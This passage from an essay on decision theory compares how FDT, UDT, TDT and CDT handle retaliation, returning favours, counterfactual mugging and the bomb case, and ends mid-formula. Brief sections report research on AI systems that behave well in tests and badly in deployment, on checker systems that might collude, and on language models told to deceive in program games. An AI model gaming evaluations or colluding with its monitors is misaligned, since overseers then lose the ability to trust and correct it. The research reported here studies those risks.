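Simulation has a practical advantage over proof because, as Cooper and colleagues point out, it may be impossible to prove anything useful about what a large neural network will do. However, Oesterheld's method does not work well with three or more players. Each program would have to run several simulations, each of which would start several more, and the process might never end. Cooper and colleagues propose a generalised version to deal with this.

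### Which agents would spread

Conditional cooperators do well against each other, but they might still lose out in a mixed population. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* puts FDT, CDT and EDT agents in direct evolutionary competition and argues that FDT's advantages extend to classical problems in game theory.

The result of such a competition should depend heavily on whether the agents can recognise each other. If FDT and CDT agents play the prisoner's dilemma in random pairs and everyone can tell who is who, FDT agents score 2 against each other and 1 against CDT agents, while CDT agents always score 1. FDT agents then spread, however few there are at the start.

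If agents can't tell which theory others follow, and a share q of the population follows FDT, an FDT agent gets 2q on average if all FDT agents cooperate and 1 if they all defect, so they cooperate if q is more than half. But each CDT agent then gets 1 + 2q, more than the cooperators' 2q, so CDT spreads until FDT agents no longer have a reason to cooperate.

Duclaux and colleagues studied a similar question with eight programs, including CooperateBot, DefectBot, DupocBot and CupodBot. Mutual cooperation gave each player a payoff of 2, and mutual defection gave each 0. When the programs had full access to each other's code, the game had three groups of equilibria. Both players cooperated in the first group, defected in the second, and cooperated with probability 11/18 in the third, where each averaged 1.5. In every fully cooperative equilibrium, both players used DupocBot at least one ninth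 of the time.

They then simulated populations in which the more successful programs became more common. Every population ended in full cooperation. In most of them, DupocBot survived alongside CooperateBot and a program modelled on tit for tat, since all three score 2 against each other. DefectBot could have invaded a population made up only of CooperateBots.

In a second set of simulations, each program received only partial information about its opponent. Duclaux and colleagues measured transparency as the share of uncertainty about the opponent's identity that this information removes. Each program also had a caution level, which was how probable it had to be that the opponent was one it would cooperate with before it cooperated. At a caution level of 0.8, every equilibrium was mutual defection when transparency was 0.47. At 0.48, a fully cooperative equilibrium appeared and every simulated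 population reached it. At a caution level of 0.5, the transparency needed for cooperation was no higher than 0.14. If programs required certainty, cooperation needed full transparency.

These figures depend on the choice of programs and on an unsolved problem about the length of proofs, which leaves some pairings undecided. Duclaux and colleagues assumed one answer to the problem, then repeated the analysis with the other. In the second analysis, 95.9 per cent of populations still reached full cooperation under full transparency. Under partial transparency, cooperation remained possible when transparency was high, but there was no longer a single threshold.

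One of their theorems does not depend on these details. If each player can change what her program does without changing the information the other program receives about it, and neither player randomises, the possible outcomes are exactly the equilibria of the original game. In the prisoner's dilemma, this means both players defect. Soares's AI is in a similar position if its makers can't distinguish it from a treacherous one. Tests may not help, since a program that can tell tests from real use can behave well in the tests and badly elsewhere. Duclaux and colleagues regard cooperation between AI systems as a possible danger, because systems meant to check each other might collude instead.

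### Language models in program games

Large language models can read and write code, so researchers have begun to test them in these games. Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025), in *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, gave models the code of 239 strategies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The models had to predict whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperated. The best model, OpenAI's o4-mini, was right 88 per cent of the time after the researchers removed comments and informative class names, and 84 per cent after they scrambled all the names in the code. A smaller model, Mistral Small, improved from 40 to 80 per cent on the original code when it reasoned step by step.

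The test measures something different from C, so these accuracies may not support cooperation even though they look high enough. CooperateBot and FairBot would both cooperate in all ten rounds, but only FairBot gives an opponent a reason to cooperate. To tell them apart, a model would also have to predict how each program treats opponents that defect.

In a second experiment, copies of the model Kimi-K2 wrote programs to play against each other. The programs played ten rounds, then each model saw the other's code and wrote a new program. This cycle ran ten times in all. The researchers told some copies simply to maximise their score, some to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, and others to use deception where it helped. All three types generally scored best against the copies told not to deceive. The deceptive copies did not do much better than their opponents.

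The programs read their opponents' code most in the first round of writing and much less afterwards. The models rewrote their programs in response to what they had seen, and only 9.9 per cent of the later programs showed no reaction to the opponent's previous one. In the prisoner's dilemma, the models tended to settle on variants of tit for tat. Repetition alone can explain that, so the experiment provides little evidence about cooperation in a single round.

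When Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner used the scores to simulate evolution, both the honest and the deceptive types could form stable populations in the prisoner's dilemma. In a second game, in which players collect coins on a grid, the plain score-maximisers took over the population.

*Policy-Conditioned Policies for Multi-Agent Task Solving* (2025) proposes using language models, instead of proofs, to interpret an opponent's code approximately. This could make program equilibrium more practical, but FairBot's guarantee against exploitation no longer holds when the interpretation is approximate.

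### Why these programs do not retaliate

FairBot's defection against DefectBot differs from punishment in two ways. FairBot acts on what it can prove about its opponent's code, before it has seen any move, so it responds to an act it predicts or can't rule out rather than one that has already happened. Defecting also leaves FairBot better off, since it gets 1 against DefectBot and would get 0 by cooperating, whereas retaliating in the cheating game leaves the second player worse off.

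Suppose the second player in the cheating game submits a program that punishes cheating, and the first player submits one that deals honestly only if hers would punish him for cheating. Both get 2, and neither could do better by submitting a different program. If he instead submits a program that always cheats, hers punishes him and both get 0. Her program carries out the punishment because she gave up the choice of whether to punish before the game began, as she did when she left a deposit with the lawyer.

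That outcome is not a program equilibrium, because against a program that always cheats she would have done better to submit one that doesn't punish cheating. The theory determines which program she should have submitted, but not what she should do if she can still choose after he has cheated. Conitzer and Oesterheld see this as a general limit of the approach. It assumes that the people who submit the programs are rational, but does not settle how an agent that makes its own decisions should reason.

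## After the other side has cheated: where timeless and updateless theories part

A program that meets a cheat carries out its instructions, but a person in the same position still has a choice. In September 2009 the economist Robin Hanson asked the inventors of timeless and updateless decision theory what such a person should do. They were arguing on LessWrong, an online rationality forum, in the comments under Yudkowsky's *Outlawing Anthropics* (2009), a post about a probability puzzle.

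The post imagines copies of one person waking up in coloured rooms, but a commenter, Psy-Kosh, pointed out that the problem works equally well with marbles. A coin toss decides whether a bucket holds 18 green marbles and 2 red ones, or 2 green and 18 red. Twenty people who care only about their combined winnings each draw a marble without showing it to the others. An organiser then offers a bet to everyone who drew green. If they all accept, each person with a green marble gains $1 and each person with a red one loses $3.

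Before the draw, the group should plan to refuse the bet, because it would win $12 if the bucket is mostly green and lose $52 if it is mostly red, an average loss of $20. But anyone who draws a green marble can infer that the bucket is 90 per cent likely to be mostly green. The bet now looks worth $5.60 on average, so everyone who drew green accepts.

Yudkowsky called this change of mind a dynamic inconsistency. He and Wei Dai, who had proposed updateless decision theory (UDT) a month earlier, blamed it on updating, which means dropping the possibilities that one's observations rule out. Hanson thought this was a huge leap. Game theory has many ordinary examples of people who want to commit to a choice they will later regret, and he wanted to see how the new theories handled those.

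Wei Dai answered that updateless decision theory (UDT) seemed to resolve every such conflict involving one agent, but that its advice for games with several players was still an open problem. Hanson replied that the ordinary examples all involve several players. Yudkowsky, who was more confident, said that timeless decision theory (TDT) and UDT together had already dealt with the standard cases. Hanson responded with the cheating game.

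Wei Dai and Yudkowsky agreed that under UDT, the second player should punish a first player who has cheated. Yudkowsky added that this might not hold under his own theory, TDT, although under TDT the hitchhiker should still pay her driver.

### Choosing a policy without updating

Wei Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, asks the reader to imagine being an AI that can read its own source code, S. S takes everything the AI remembers and perceives as input and returns an output. Wei Dai treats the world as a larger program that runs S at certain points. The AI works out how that program would run for each output S might return for this input, and picks the output with the best expected result. As in TDT, it counts every place where the same computation occurs, but it never discards the possible worlds that its input rules out.

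His first example is counterfactual mugging. A predictor tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he asks the AI for $100. If it lands tails, he pays the AI $10,000, but only if he forecast that the AI would have paid the $100 after heads. Once the coin has landed heads, paying can only cost the AI money, so CDT and EDT recommend refusing, although followers of either theory would have seen the value of agreeing to pay before the toss. An AI that follows UDT compares paying and refusing as they looked before the toss. If the forecasts are perfect, an AI that pays loses $100 half the time and gains $10,000 the other half, an average gain of $4,950. Even with imperfect forecasts, paying is better as long as it raises the chance of a favourable forecast by more than one percentage point.

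*Updateless Decision Theory*, an entry in LessWrong's reference wiki, sets the rule beside EDT's. After observing o, a follower of EDT chooses the act a that maximises

E(U | act = a, observation = o),

where U is her utility and E is its expected value. The first version of UDT leaves out the observation and maximises

E(U | act = a),

where "act" still means what she does on observing o.

Wei Dai later found a flaw in this version. Suppose someone tosses a coin, shows the agent the result and offers her $10 or $20. He also simulates what she would have chosen after the other result, and gives her nothing if the two choices differ. If she expects that she would have taken $10 after tails, under the rule she takes $10 after heads, so she may take $10 whichever way the coin lands. In the revised version, UDT 1.1, she chooses a whole policy π, the one that maximises E(U | policy = π), and then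 does what it prescribes for what she has observed. "Always take $20" is better than "always take $10", so she takes $20.

An agent who doesn't update in this sense can still learn from experience. In another of Wei Dai's examples, an AI draws balls without replacement from an urn containing five red and five white. Before each draw it states the probability of red, and a scoring rule rewards accuracy. The best policy is to say one half before the first draw and, if that ball is red, four ninths before the second. Ordinary updating produces the same answers. The two methods lead to different choices when an agent's response to one observation affects what happens in cases where she would have observed something else.

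The cheating game is such a case, because how the second player would respond to cheating affects whether the first player deals honestly. In the wiki entry's version, Alice threatens to hunt Bob down and beat him up if he steals from her, and he steals a small amount anyway. Under CDT, she should let it go. Under UDT, she should carry out the threat, provided that Bob was unlikely to steal from someone who would, since such a person rarely has to follow through. UDT therefore gives up subgame perfection, which would require her to do whatever is best from the theft onwards.

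### The two games before anyone has moved

Suppose the first player forecasts what the second would do at the last move and is right with probability r. He helps only if he expects her to help him in return, and he cheats only if he expects her to leave the cheating unpunished. Her average payoff under each policy is then as follows.

| Second player's policy | Payoff if his forecast is right | Payoff if his forecast is wrong | Average |
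|---|---|---|---|
| Return help | 2 | 1 | 1 + r |
| Keep the benefit | 1 | 3 | 3 − 2r |
| Punish a cheat | 2 | 0 | 2r |
| Let a cheat pass | 1 | 2 | 2 − r |

Punishing is better than letting a cheat pass when r is above two thirds, the same threshold as for returning help. The advantage, 3r − 2, is also the same in both games. At 90 per cent accuracy, a policy of returning help raises her average from 1.2 to 1.9, and a policy of punishing raises it from 1.1 to 1.8.

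The advantages are equal even though she gives up 1 unit far more often in the returned-help game than in the cheating game. With an accuracy of 90 per cent, either policy raises the chance that the first player behaves well from 10 to 90 per cent. Help is worth 2 units to her if she returns nothing, so in the returned-help game this change is worth 1.6. But she gives up 1 unit to return the help nine times in ten, which leaves a gain of 0.7. In the cheating game, honest dealing is worth only 1 unit more to her than being cheated and letting it pass, so the change is worth 0.8. She gives up 1 unit to punish only one time in ten, which also leaves 0.7.

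A UDT agent chooses between policies by these averages, so she treats the games alike. If the first player is a good enough predictor, she returns his help and punishes his cheating. She doesn't have to form an intention or say anything beforehand. When she finds that he has cheated, she works out which policy looked best before she knew, and follows it.

### First players who cheat regardless

The result changes if some first players pay no attention to forecasts. Suppose a share s of them cheat whatever the second player would do, and the rest behave as before. A policy of punishing now gives her 2r(1 − s) on average, because she gets 0 from everyone who cheats regardless. A policy of letting cheats pass gives her (2 − r)(1 − s) + s. Punishing is better when

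s < (3r − 2) / (3r − 1).

At 90 per cent accuracy, the limit is about 0.41. If one first player in five cheats regardless, punishing gives her 1.44 and letting cheats pass gives her 1.08. If half of them do, punishing gives her 0.90 and letting cheats pass gives her 1.05, so UDT recommends letting cheats pass. The limit falls as forecasts become less accurate, to 0.2 at 75 per cent accuracy, and is only one half even when forecasts are perfect.

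So UDT recommends retaliating only against the kind of person who usually responds to the prospect of retaliation. If the second player could recognise the people who would cheat even if they expected punishment, and nobody else could pass for one of them, the best policy would be to punish all cheating except theirs.

First players who never help anyone don't affect the case for returning help, because the second player gets 1 from them whether or not she would have returned help. First players who help everybody, like the unconditional cooperators that Soares compares to rocks, weaken that case. Returning help is the better policy only while their share is below the same limit, about 0.41 at 90 per cent accuracy. In the cheating game, the number of first players who are honest with everyone makes no difference.

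### What a TDT agent learns from being cheated

Yudkowsky explained to Hanson that a hitchhiker who follows TDT pays the driver because, once in town, she can reason that she would not have had the ride if she did not pay. If she had fully updated on her rescue, she would consider only the cases in which the driver had already brought her to town, and in all of those she is better off keeping the money. A second player who fully updated on having received help would likewise keep the benefit.

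TDT therefore recommends that the second player return help only if she supposes that the first player would have acted differently had she chosen differently, even though she has already received his help. TDT allows this because it holds fixed only what does not depend on the output of her computation, and his help depends on that output through his forecast of her choice. What she has seen can change her beliefs about what sort of person he is without fixing what he would have done had she chosen differently.

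The same reasoning may not support punishing a first player who has already cheated. A second player who was going to punish cheating expected him to forecast this and deal honestly. Yudkowsky argues that when the first player cheats anyway, she learns that she was wrong about him. She may then no longer have a motive to punish him, because his conduct seems never to have depended on hers.

Yudkowsky also gave a more general reason for the trouble, which is that TDT is guaranteed to give the best results only in problems where the payoff depends on the actual decision alone. In the cheating game, her payoff also depends on what she would do in a situation that may never arise.

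The more likely she thinks it is that he ignores forecasts, the weaker her motive becomes. Being cheated does not prove that he ignores them, since a good predictor also cheats anyone he expects to let it pass. We can illustrate Yudkowsky's brief remark with numbers. Suppose one first player in five ignores forecasts, always cheating in one game and always helping in the other, while the rest forecast with 90 per cent accuracy. After seeing what he did, the second player revises her estimate of the chance that he ignores forecasts. She then follows the TDT procedure, supposing that a player who responds to forecasts would have acted differently if her output had been different. Her conclusion depends on what she had expected herself to do.

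| What she sees | What she expected to do | Chance that he ignores forecasts | Value of returning or punishing | Value of not doing so |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He helped | Return the help | 22% | 1.92 | 1.59 |
| He helped | Keep the benefit | 71% | 1.97 | 2.49 |
| He cheated | Punish him | 71% | 0.51 | 1.03 |
| He cheated | Let it pass | 22% | 1.41 | 1.08 |

In the returned-help game, if she expects to return help, receiving it is evidence that he foresaw this, so she has good reason to go through with it. In the cheating game, expecting to make either choice gives her a reason to make the other. If she expects to punish, his cheating is evidence that he ignores forecasts, so punishing looks pointless. If she expects to let it pass, he has done what a good predictor would do, so punishing looks worthwhile. She therefore cannot settle on either choice while being certain that she will make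 it.

A UDT agent does not have this problem, because she chooses her policy using her original estimate that one first player in five ignores forecasts. This is below the limit of 0.41, so she returns help and punishes cheats. She may well believe, on the evidence, that the man in front of her would have cheated anyone, but she still punishes him because her policy already took people like him into account.

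### How functional decision theory treats observations

Yudkowsky and Soares later had to decide how functional decision theory (FDT), their successor to TDT, should deal with observations. *Functional Decision Theory* defines the recommended act, given an observation x, as the act a that maximises

E(V | do(FDT(P, G, x) = a)).

Here V is the value of the outcome, P is the agent's set of probabilities, and G is a graph showing what depends on what. The "do" operator sets the output of the agent's decision function to a and recalculates everything that depends on it. The corresponding formula for CDT is

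E(V | do(act = a), observation = x).

A follower of CDT therefore considers only the cases that fit what she has seen. In the formula for FDT, the observation x appears only in the description of the decision function. It specifies which output the agent is choosing, the one her function gives for input x, but does not rule out cases in which she would have seen something else.

The paper applies this to a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor fills the large box if he forecasts that the agent will take only that box when she sees both full. An FDT agent who sees the million dollars still considers what would follow if her function returned "take both" on seeing two full boxes. The predictor would probably have foreseen this and left the large box empty. If he is 99 per cent accurate, she calculates that taking one box is worth about $990,000 and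 taking both is worth at most $11,000, so she takes only the large box and leaves the extra $1,000.

The same calculation gives UDT's answer in the cheating game. The agent has seen the first player cheat, and asks what would follow from each output for that input. If the output is "punish", he probably forecast it and dealt honestly, which gives her 2r on average. If the output is "let it pass", she gets 2 − r. So FDT as published recommends retaliating when r is above two thirds, which agrees with UDT rather than TDT. The paper names Gauthier's 1994 article among the forerunners of FDT, but Gauthier argued there against carrying out such a threat.

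This result requires the agent to treat the cheating as the input x. If she used it to revise P before applying the formula, she could conclude that the first player ignores forecasts, and so lose her motive to punish, as in TDT. Yudkowsky and Soares's description of an agent's model of the world is loose enough to include beliefs she has already revised from experience.

In a footnote, Yudkowsky and Soares say they prefer a version of FDT in which agents choose policies instead of single acts, as in UDT 1.1. They note that this matters in some problems with several agents. It makes no difference in either of the two small games, where the second player has only one choice to make. The theories differ more in how they handle the supposition that one's output is *a*. FDT relies on a graph of dependencies, and Yudkowsky and Soares say that how to construct this graph is perhaps the theory's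 largest open problem. In a remark quoted on the LessWrong wiki, Soares says that Wei Dai does not endorse this approach and hopes to get the same results by conditioning on evidence, as EDT does, with probabilities that also cover uncertainty about logic.

Yudkowsky and Soares defend their treatment of observations partly by appealing to the value of information. Economists usually assume that a rational person never expects free information to make her worse off, but a follower of EDT would pay for a blindfold to avoid seeing into the transparent boxes. In the two games, if she had to decide before learning what the first player had done, her choice would be evidence of his forecast, and at 90 per cent accuracy she would return help and punish cheats. Once she knows what he did, she would do neither. She would therefore pay up to 0.7 units in either game to avoid finding out. A follower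 of FDT would pay nothing, because she makes the same choice whether she knows or not.

### A cheat that should have been impossible

If the first player's forecasts are never wrong and he always acts on them, he will never cheat someone who would punish him. If the second player is certain of all this, and certain that she would punish, then being cheated contradicts her beliefs. Yudkowsky raised this problem in the thread and was not sure that UDT could handle it. The second player might conclude that nobody who reasons as she does could be in her position, and it is unclear what she should then do under UDT.

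If she would respond to being cheated by concluding that he cannot predict her and that punishing him is therefore pointless, a perfect predictor would foresee this and cheat her, even though that was supposed to be impossible. She can make cheating impossible only by being ready to punish him even after she has seen him cheat.

Another participant answered that a decision procedure should be uncertain about such things rather than mistaken. If she allows some chance that he will cheat regardless, being cheated no longer contradicts her beliefs. If everyone else forecasts perfectly, punishing remains the better policy as long as fewer than half of first players cheat regardless.

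Wei Dai's way of writing problems as programs offers a solution that does not depend on doubt. In his program for counterfactual mugging, the predictor asks what S returns for the input "heads", even when the coin has landed tails. That question has an answer whether or not S ever receives "heads" from a real coin. The first player can likewise ask how the second player would respond to a cheat that never takes place, and her response determines how he treats her. Yudkowsky similarly suggested that, to find the copy of herself in the first player's reasoning, she may have to start from his uncertainty about what she will do instead of from her own certainty.

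A player who returns help never faces this problem with a perfect predictor, because he gives the help she expected.

### When each side ignores the other's forecast

Wei Dai pointed out a more serious difficulty when he answered Hanson's question about the cheating game. The first player can use the same reasoning as the second. He could decide to cheat whatever he forecasts, expecting her to predict this and see that punishing him would achieve nothing. If both can predict perfectly, they are in effect choosing between policies, with these payoffs (first player, second player):

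| | She punishes cheats | She lets cheats pass |
|---|---|---|
| He cheats only if he forecasts that she will let it pass | 2, 2 | 3, 1 |
| He cheats regardless | 0, 0 | 3, 1 |

Two pairs of policies are Nash equilibria. In one, he responds to his forecast, she punishes cheating, and each gets 2. In the other, he cheats regardless, she doesn't punish him, and he gets 3 while she gets 1. Each player prefers the equilibrium in which the other adapts. If he cheats regardless and she punishes him, each expecting the other to adapt, both get 0.

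Under UDT, each of them should choose the policy with the best expected result, but that result depends on which policy responds to the other. She should punish cheats if his policy depends on hers, but leave them unpunished if hers depends on his. UDT doesn't specify which is the case, so each agent has to rely on its beliefs about how the two computations are related. Wei Dai called the part of the agent that supplies those beliefs a "mathematical intuition subroutine" and left open how it should work.

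Wei Dai at first described the drawback of his theory as turning sequential games into simultaneous ones, which have more equilibria. Another commenter replied that game theorists do this all the time and then use subgame perfection to remove the unwanted equilibria. Wei Dai accepted the correction and said the problem was instead that backward induction no longer seems reasonable under UDT, and that it is unclear what could replace it to narrow down the solutions.

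There are more solutions than these two. A one in three chance of punishment is enough to keep the first player honest, so if he can forecast her exact chance of punishing, she could punish slightly more than a third of cheats, chosen at random. This would deter him as well as punishing every cheat, and she would lose less when she met someone who cheats regardless. If all the other first players forecast perfectly, this policy would be better than letting every cheat pass even when nearly three quarters of first players cheat regardless, whereas punishing every cheat would be better only when fewer than half do.

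The returned-help game does not produce the same stand-off, because the first player gains nothing by ignoring his forecast of what his partner will do. If he never helps, he gets 1, even when helping a partner who returns help would have got him 2. If he always helps, he gets 0 from any partner who keeps the benefit.

Knowing too much about the other player can still prevent cooperation, even without any observation to update on, because working out a player's move can have the same effect as updating on it. In another discussion in 2009, Wei Dai imagined a prisoner's dilemma in which one player moves first and the other sees the move before replying. An updateless second player can ignore what she has seen and cooperate because their decisions are linked. But suppose she has more computing power and can simulate the first player in full. She is then no longer uncertain about what he will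 do, so her calculations treat her choice as independent of his, and she defects. He expects this and defects too.

Another participant objected that the first player's move might depend on hers. In that case, a good analysis would show how he responds to each of her possible choices instead of giving a single answer. Wei Dai replied that she could keep simulating him until he ran out of time and had to choose. Wei Dai added the example to his list of unsolved problems.

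### The verdicts compared

Gauthier's 1984 theory and UDT both support returning help and retaliating. Gauthier's theory requires the second player to have formed an intention that was worth forming, while UDT requires only that the policy looked best in advance, even if she never thought about it. TDT may lead to the same pair of choices as Gauthier's 1994 test, but her reason for not retaliating under TDT is that she has changed her mind about whether the first player was responding to her.

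The table assumes that the first player forecasts with accuracy r, and that the second player has already received help or suffered a cheat.

| Theory | Should she return help? | Should she retaliate? |
|---|---|---|
| CDT | No | No |
| Gauthier 1984 | Yes, if she sincerely committed herself to it | Yes, if the threat was worth making in advance |
| Gauthier 1994 | Yes, if she is still better off than if she had never committed herself | No, unless the threat belongs to a policy that has left her better off overall |
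| TDT | Yes, if r is above two thirds and she still believes that his help depended on her choice | Unsettled, because the cheat may convince her that he was not responding to her |
| UDT | Yes, if r is above two thirds and few enough first players help regardless | Yes, if r is above two thirds and few enough first players cheat regardless |

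## Whether to follow a policy whose benefit is already lost

A second player who follows UDT punishes a cheat even if she has come to believe that he would have cheated anyone. She accepts a loss to carry out a policy that was supposed to make him deal honestly with her, and she knows that it failed. Critics of UDT and FDT think she should not punish him at that point, however good the policy looked before he moved.

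In *On Functional Decision Theory* (2018), the philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz describes someone who can escape ruin by paying a blackmailer one dollar. Yudkowsky and Soares's functional decision theory (FDT) advises against paying, because blackmailers seldom approach people who refuse. Schwarz asks how this could matter to someone who already faces the demand: "Not being blackmailed isn't on the table." He assumes that the blackmailer is very reliable at predicting who will pay but can make mistakes, so a follower of FDT could face the demand. He also assumes that she will never be in a similar position again, so refusing cannot earn her a useful reputation.

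The cheating game already meets both conditions, and once the first player has cheated, honest dealing is also no longer possible. If his forecasts are 90 per cent accurate, a policy of punishing is worth 1.8 to the second player. All of that value comes from the nine cases in ten in which he deals honestly and she does not punish him. Schwarz makes the same point about blackmail, where FDT assesses an act by situations in which the agent never performs it.

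Schwarz thinks it would be insane not to pay the dollar, while Yudkowsky and Soares think it would be irrational to pay. He says neither side can prove its view from neutral premises, and he doesn't claim that his argument refutes FDT.

### The bomb

The philosopher William MacAskill devised a harsher example in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory* (2019). An agent must take one of two open boxes, Left or Right. Taking Right costs her $100. Taking Left is free, but she can see a bomb in it that will burn her to death if she takes it. A predictor, now long dead, simulated her choice. He put the bomb in Left if he forecast that she would take Right, and kept Left empty otherwise. His forecasts are wrong once in a trillion trillion times. He left a note saying that he forecast Right. She is the last person in the universe, and nobody will ever predict her choices again.

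Under CDT and EDT, she should take Right and pay the $100. Under FDT, she should take Left, because if her decision function returned "Left" on seeing the bomb, the simulation would almost certainly have returned "Left" too, and the predictor would have put no bomb in the box. A policy of taking Left kills her once in a trillion trillion times, while taking Right almost always costs her $100. Left is therefore better unless she values her life at more than a hundred trillion trillion dollars.

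This assumes that the simulated agent also saw a bomb. A commenter on the essay pointed out that if the simulation saw an empty box, it would have taken Left regardless of what the real agent does on seeing a bomb. Under UDT, she should then take Right.

The case matches the punishment of a cheat step by step:

1. The other side treats the agent better if it expects her to choose the act that could hurt her. The first player deals honestly if he expects punishment, and the predictor leaves Left empty if he expects her to take it.
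2. Being ready to choose that act therefore usually costs her nothing. She has no cheat to punish, or the box she takes is empty.
3. This time the forecast is wrong. The first player cheats someone who will punish him, or the predictor puts a bomb in front of someone who will take Left.
4. She learns this before she chooses, so the policy can no longer bring her the benefit she wanted from it.
5. She can still limit her loss, by letting the cheat pass and keeping 1, or by paying $100 and staying alive. If she follows the policy, she gets 0 in the first case and dies in the second.

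In the bomb case there is no offender, so a sense that cheats deserve punishment can't affect our judgement. A second player who follows TDT might excuse herself from punishing a cheat by deciding that the cheat had never been responding to her. The agent with the bomb has no such excuse, because MacAskill stipulates that the predictor acted on its forecast.

MacAskill thinks that FDT violates a basic principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain of the state of the world and of what each act would bring her should choose the act with the highest payoff. Punishing a cheat violates the principle, because it yields 0 instead of 1. But returning help also violates it, because it yields 2 instead of 3, and so does paying the driver who rescued the hitchhiker. Anyone who objects to retaliation but thinks the hitchhiker should pay therefore needs a narrower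 objection. Gauthier's 1994 test provides one, because it lets a person drop a commitment that would leave her worse off than if she had never made it. By that test, she should return the help, let the cheat pass and take Right.

FDT's advice about the bomb also depends on the agent being almost perfectly sure of how the predictor works. Suppose she values her life at $10 million and thought beforehand that there was more than a one in 100,000 chance that he would plant a bomb whatever he predicted. A policy of taking Left would then cost her more than $100 on average, so UDT would recommend Right. MacAskill can rule out such doubts in a thought experiment, but a real person could hardly be so sure. The bomb case is therefore more useful as a test of the principle behind UDT than as a guide to what followers of UDT would do.

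### Paying after a lost toss

The cheat and the bomb both appear because a forecast failed or the other side ignored it. Counterfactual mugging, the example Wei Dai used in presenting UDT, does not require a failed or ignored forecast. The agent has lost a coin toss that could have won her $10,000, and the predictor asks her for $100.

*Counterfactual Mugging* (Nesov, 2009) sets up the game to leave as few ordinary reasons for paying as possible. The agent first hears of the game after the coin toss, so she could not have committed to paying beforehand. She will never meet the predictor again. Nesov also assumes that if the universe splits into branches, the coin landed the same way in nearly all of them, so she can't justify paying by supposing that another version of her is collecting the money.

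She was also as likely to lose the toss as to win it, so she can't dismiss her loss as a rare event. Under UDT, she should still pay. According to LessWrong Wiki's *Counterfactual mugging*, TDT's recommendation seems undefined, although Yudkowsky argued for paying if the game recurs.

One commenter under Nesov's post tried to make paying seem natural with an example. Your neighbour Bob spends $100 to buy you one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. He picks the wrong one and asks you for his money back. Several people agreed that you owe Bob the $100. But Bob is a friend who did you a favour, and others replied that paying him is an investment in the friendship. The predictor did the agent no favour and has no friendship with her.

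Another commenter imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to anyone who would have refused to pay the first. If an agent might meet either of them, paying the first is the better policy only if the chance of meeting No-mega is below about one in three. An updateless agent must still consider No-mega after meeting the first predictor, because she chooses her policy using the probabilities she had before she met either. UDT's recommendation therefore depends on her early guesses about what kinds of predictor exist, and it is hard to see what she could base those guesses on. She has more evidence in the cheating game, because she can observe how often people cheat those who are known to punish.

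### Who does better

The most common defence of paying, punishing and taking Left is that agents who do these things end up better off. For example, Levinstein and Soares argue in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that FDT agents outperform CDT and EDT agents when accurate predictors are present. Whether this is true depends on which agents we compare. Suppose 1,000 people who punish cheats and 1,000 who don't each play the cheating game once, with first players whose forecasts are 90 per cent accurate.

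| Second players | First player was honest | First player cheated | Total payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 who punish cheats | 900 get 2 each | 100 get 0 each | 1,800 |
| 1,000 who let cheats pass | 100 get 2 each | 900 get 1 each | 1,100 |

The punishers do much better as a group, but among people who have been cheated, everyone who lets it pass does better than everyone who punishes. Schwarz accepts that selfish FDT agents often do better on average across a whole population. He thinks it is fairer to test a decision theory by how well its followers do in the situations they actually face, however those situations arose. CDT agents usually do better by that test, though he admits he can't prove it is the right test.

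Even when whole groups are compared, which disposition does better depends on the problems people are likely to face. In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem* (2022), Schwarz describes "Newcomb's Revenge", in which a demon puts $1,000,000 in an opaque box only for people who would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem. Everyone takes both boxes in the revenge problem, so people who would take one box in the original leave with $1,000, and those who would take both leave with $1,001,000. If the forecasts are perfect, the disposition to take one box in the original earns more on average only if the original problem is at least slightly more likely than the revenge.

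Schwarz sees no reason to expect agents who reward such a policy more than agents who reward the opposite. A commenter replied that in everyday life many people trust those they judge trustworthy, while demons who reward the opposite are rare. This seems right about returning favours but is less clear about punishing cheats, since people may also avoid someone they expect to retaliate. Schwarz answered that real people also care about integrity, their reputation and punishing unfairness, so CDT may already advise them to cooperate.

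He would therefore build a successful agent by giving a follower of CDT different motives. A vengeful one deters blackmailers as well as a follower of FDT does, and one who cares about her twin cooperates with her in the prisoner's dilemma. This may be good advice for designing an agent, but it works by changing the payoffs, as anger and MacIntosh's changes of desire do.

In another of Schwarz's cases, a follower of FDT does worse even though nobody is trying to penalise people for following it. A man knows that having children would make him miserable. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended against having children, he would probably not exist, and he would rather exist in misery than not at all. FDT therefore recommends that he have children. The man has already benefited from the policy, like a player who has already received help, but Schwarz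 still thinks it absurd for him to make himself miserable by following it. His objection, like MacAskill's principle, therefore applies to gratitude as well as to retaliation.

### Judging the choice before the observation

Abram Demski, who defends UDT in a reply to MacAskill, would compare the whole groups. He says the best policy has the highest expected value according to the agent's prior, the probabilities she had before observing anything. He also thinks that anyone who describes a decision problem should be able to say how agents come to face it, and that we should judge agents by how they do in that whole process. MacAskill's description of the bomb case implies that nearly everyone who would take Left finds it empty. Demski sees no reason to ignore those people and look only at the one who burns.

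MacAskill objects that a prior can be out of date. Suppose someone expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus ones, but has since tasted both and found she prefers hummus. Choosing by her prior seems to mean choosing avocado. Demski answers that the best policy by her prior is to eat whichever she turns out to prefer, so she takes the hummus. As in Wei Dai's urn example, UDT and ordinary updating agree here.

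This answers the example about sandwiches, but it doesn't explain why someone who can see a bomb should still care about cases in which she would not have seen one. Christopher Meacham had considered a similar complaint in *Binding and Its Consequences* (2010), which defends a theory much like UDT. He starts from an example with no predictor. Satan cuts an apple into infinitely many pieces, each half the size of the one before, and offers them to Eve one by one within two minutes. She gains 1 unit from eating the whole apple, but loses 10 if she accepts infinitely many pieces, because she is then expelled from Eden. Whatever she does about the other pieces, accepting one more leaves her better off, so she accepts them all and ends with −9.

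Eve could avoid this by binding herself to stop after the first hundred pieces. Frank Arntzenius, Adam Elga and John Hawthorne, who devised the example, concluded that nothing is wrong with standard decision theory and that Eve merely lacks a useful ability. Meacham thinks this amounts to saying that she would be fine if she were in a different situation. He proposes "cohesive decision theory", which tells an agent to do whatever she would have bound herself to do if she had been able to. It ranks each complete strategy S by

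CoEU(S) = Σ ic(w : S) · iu(w),

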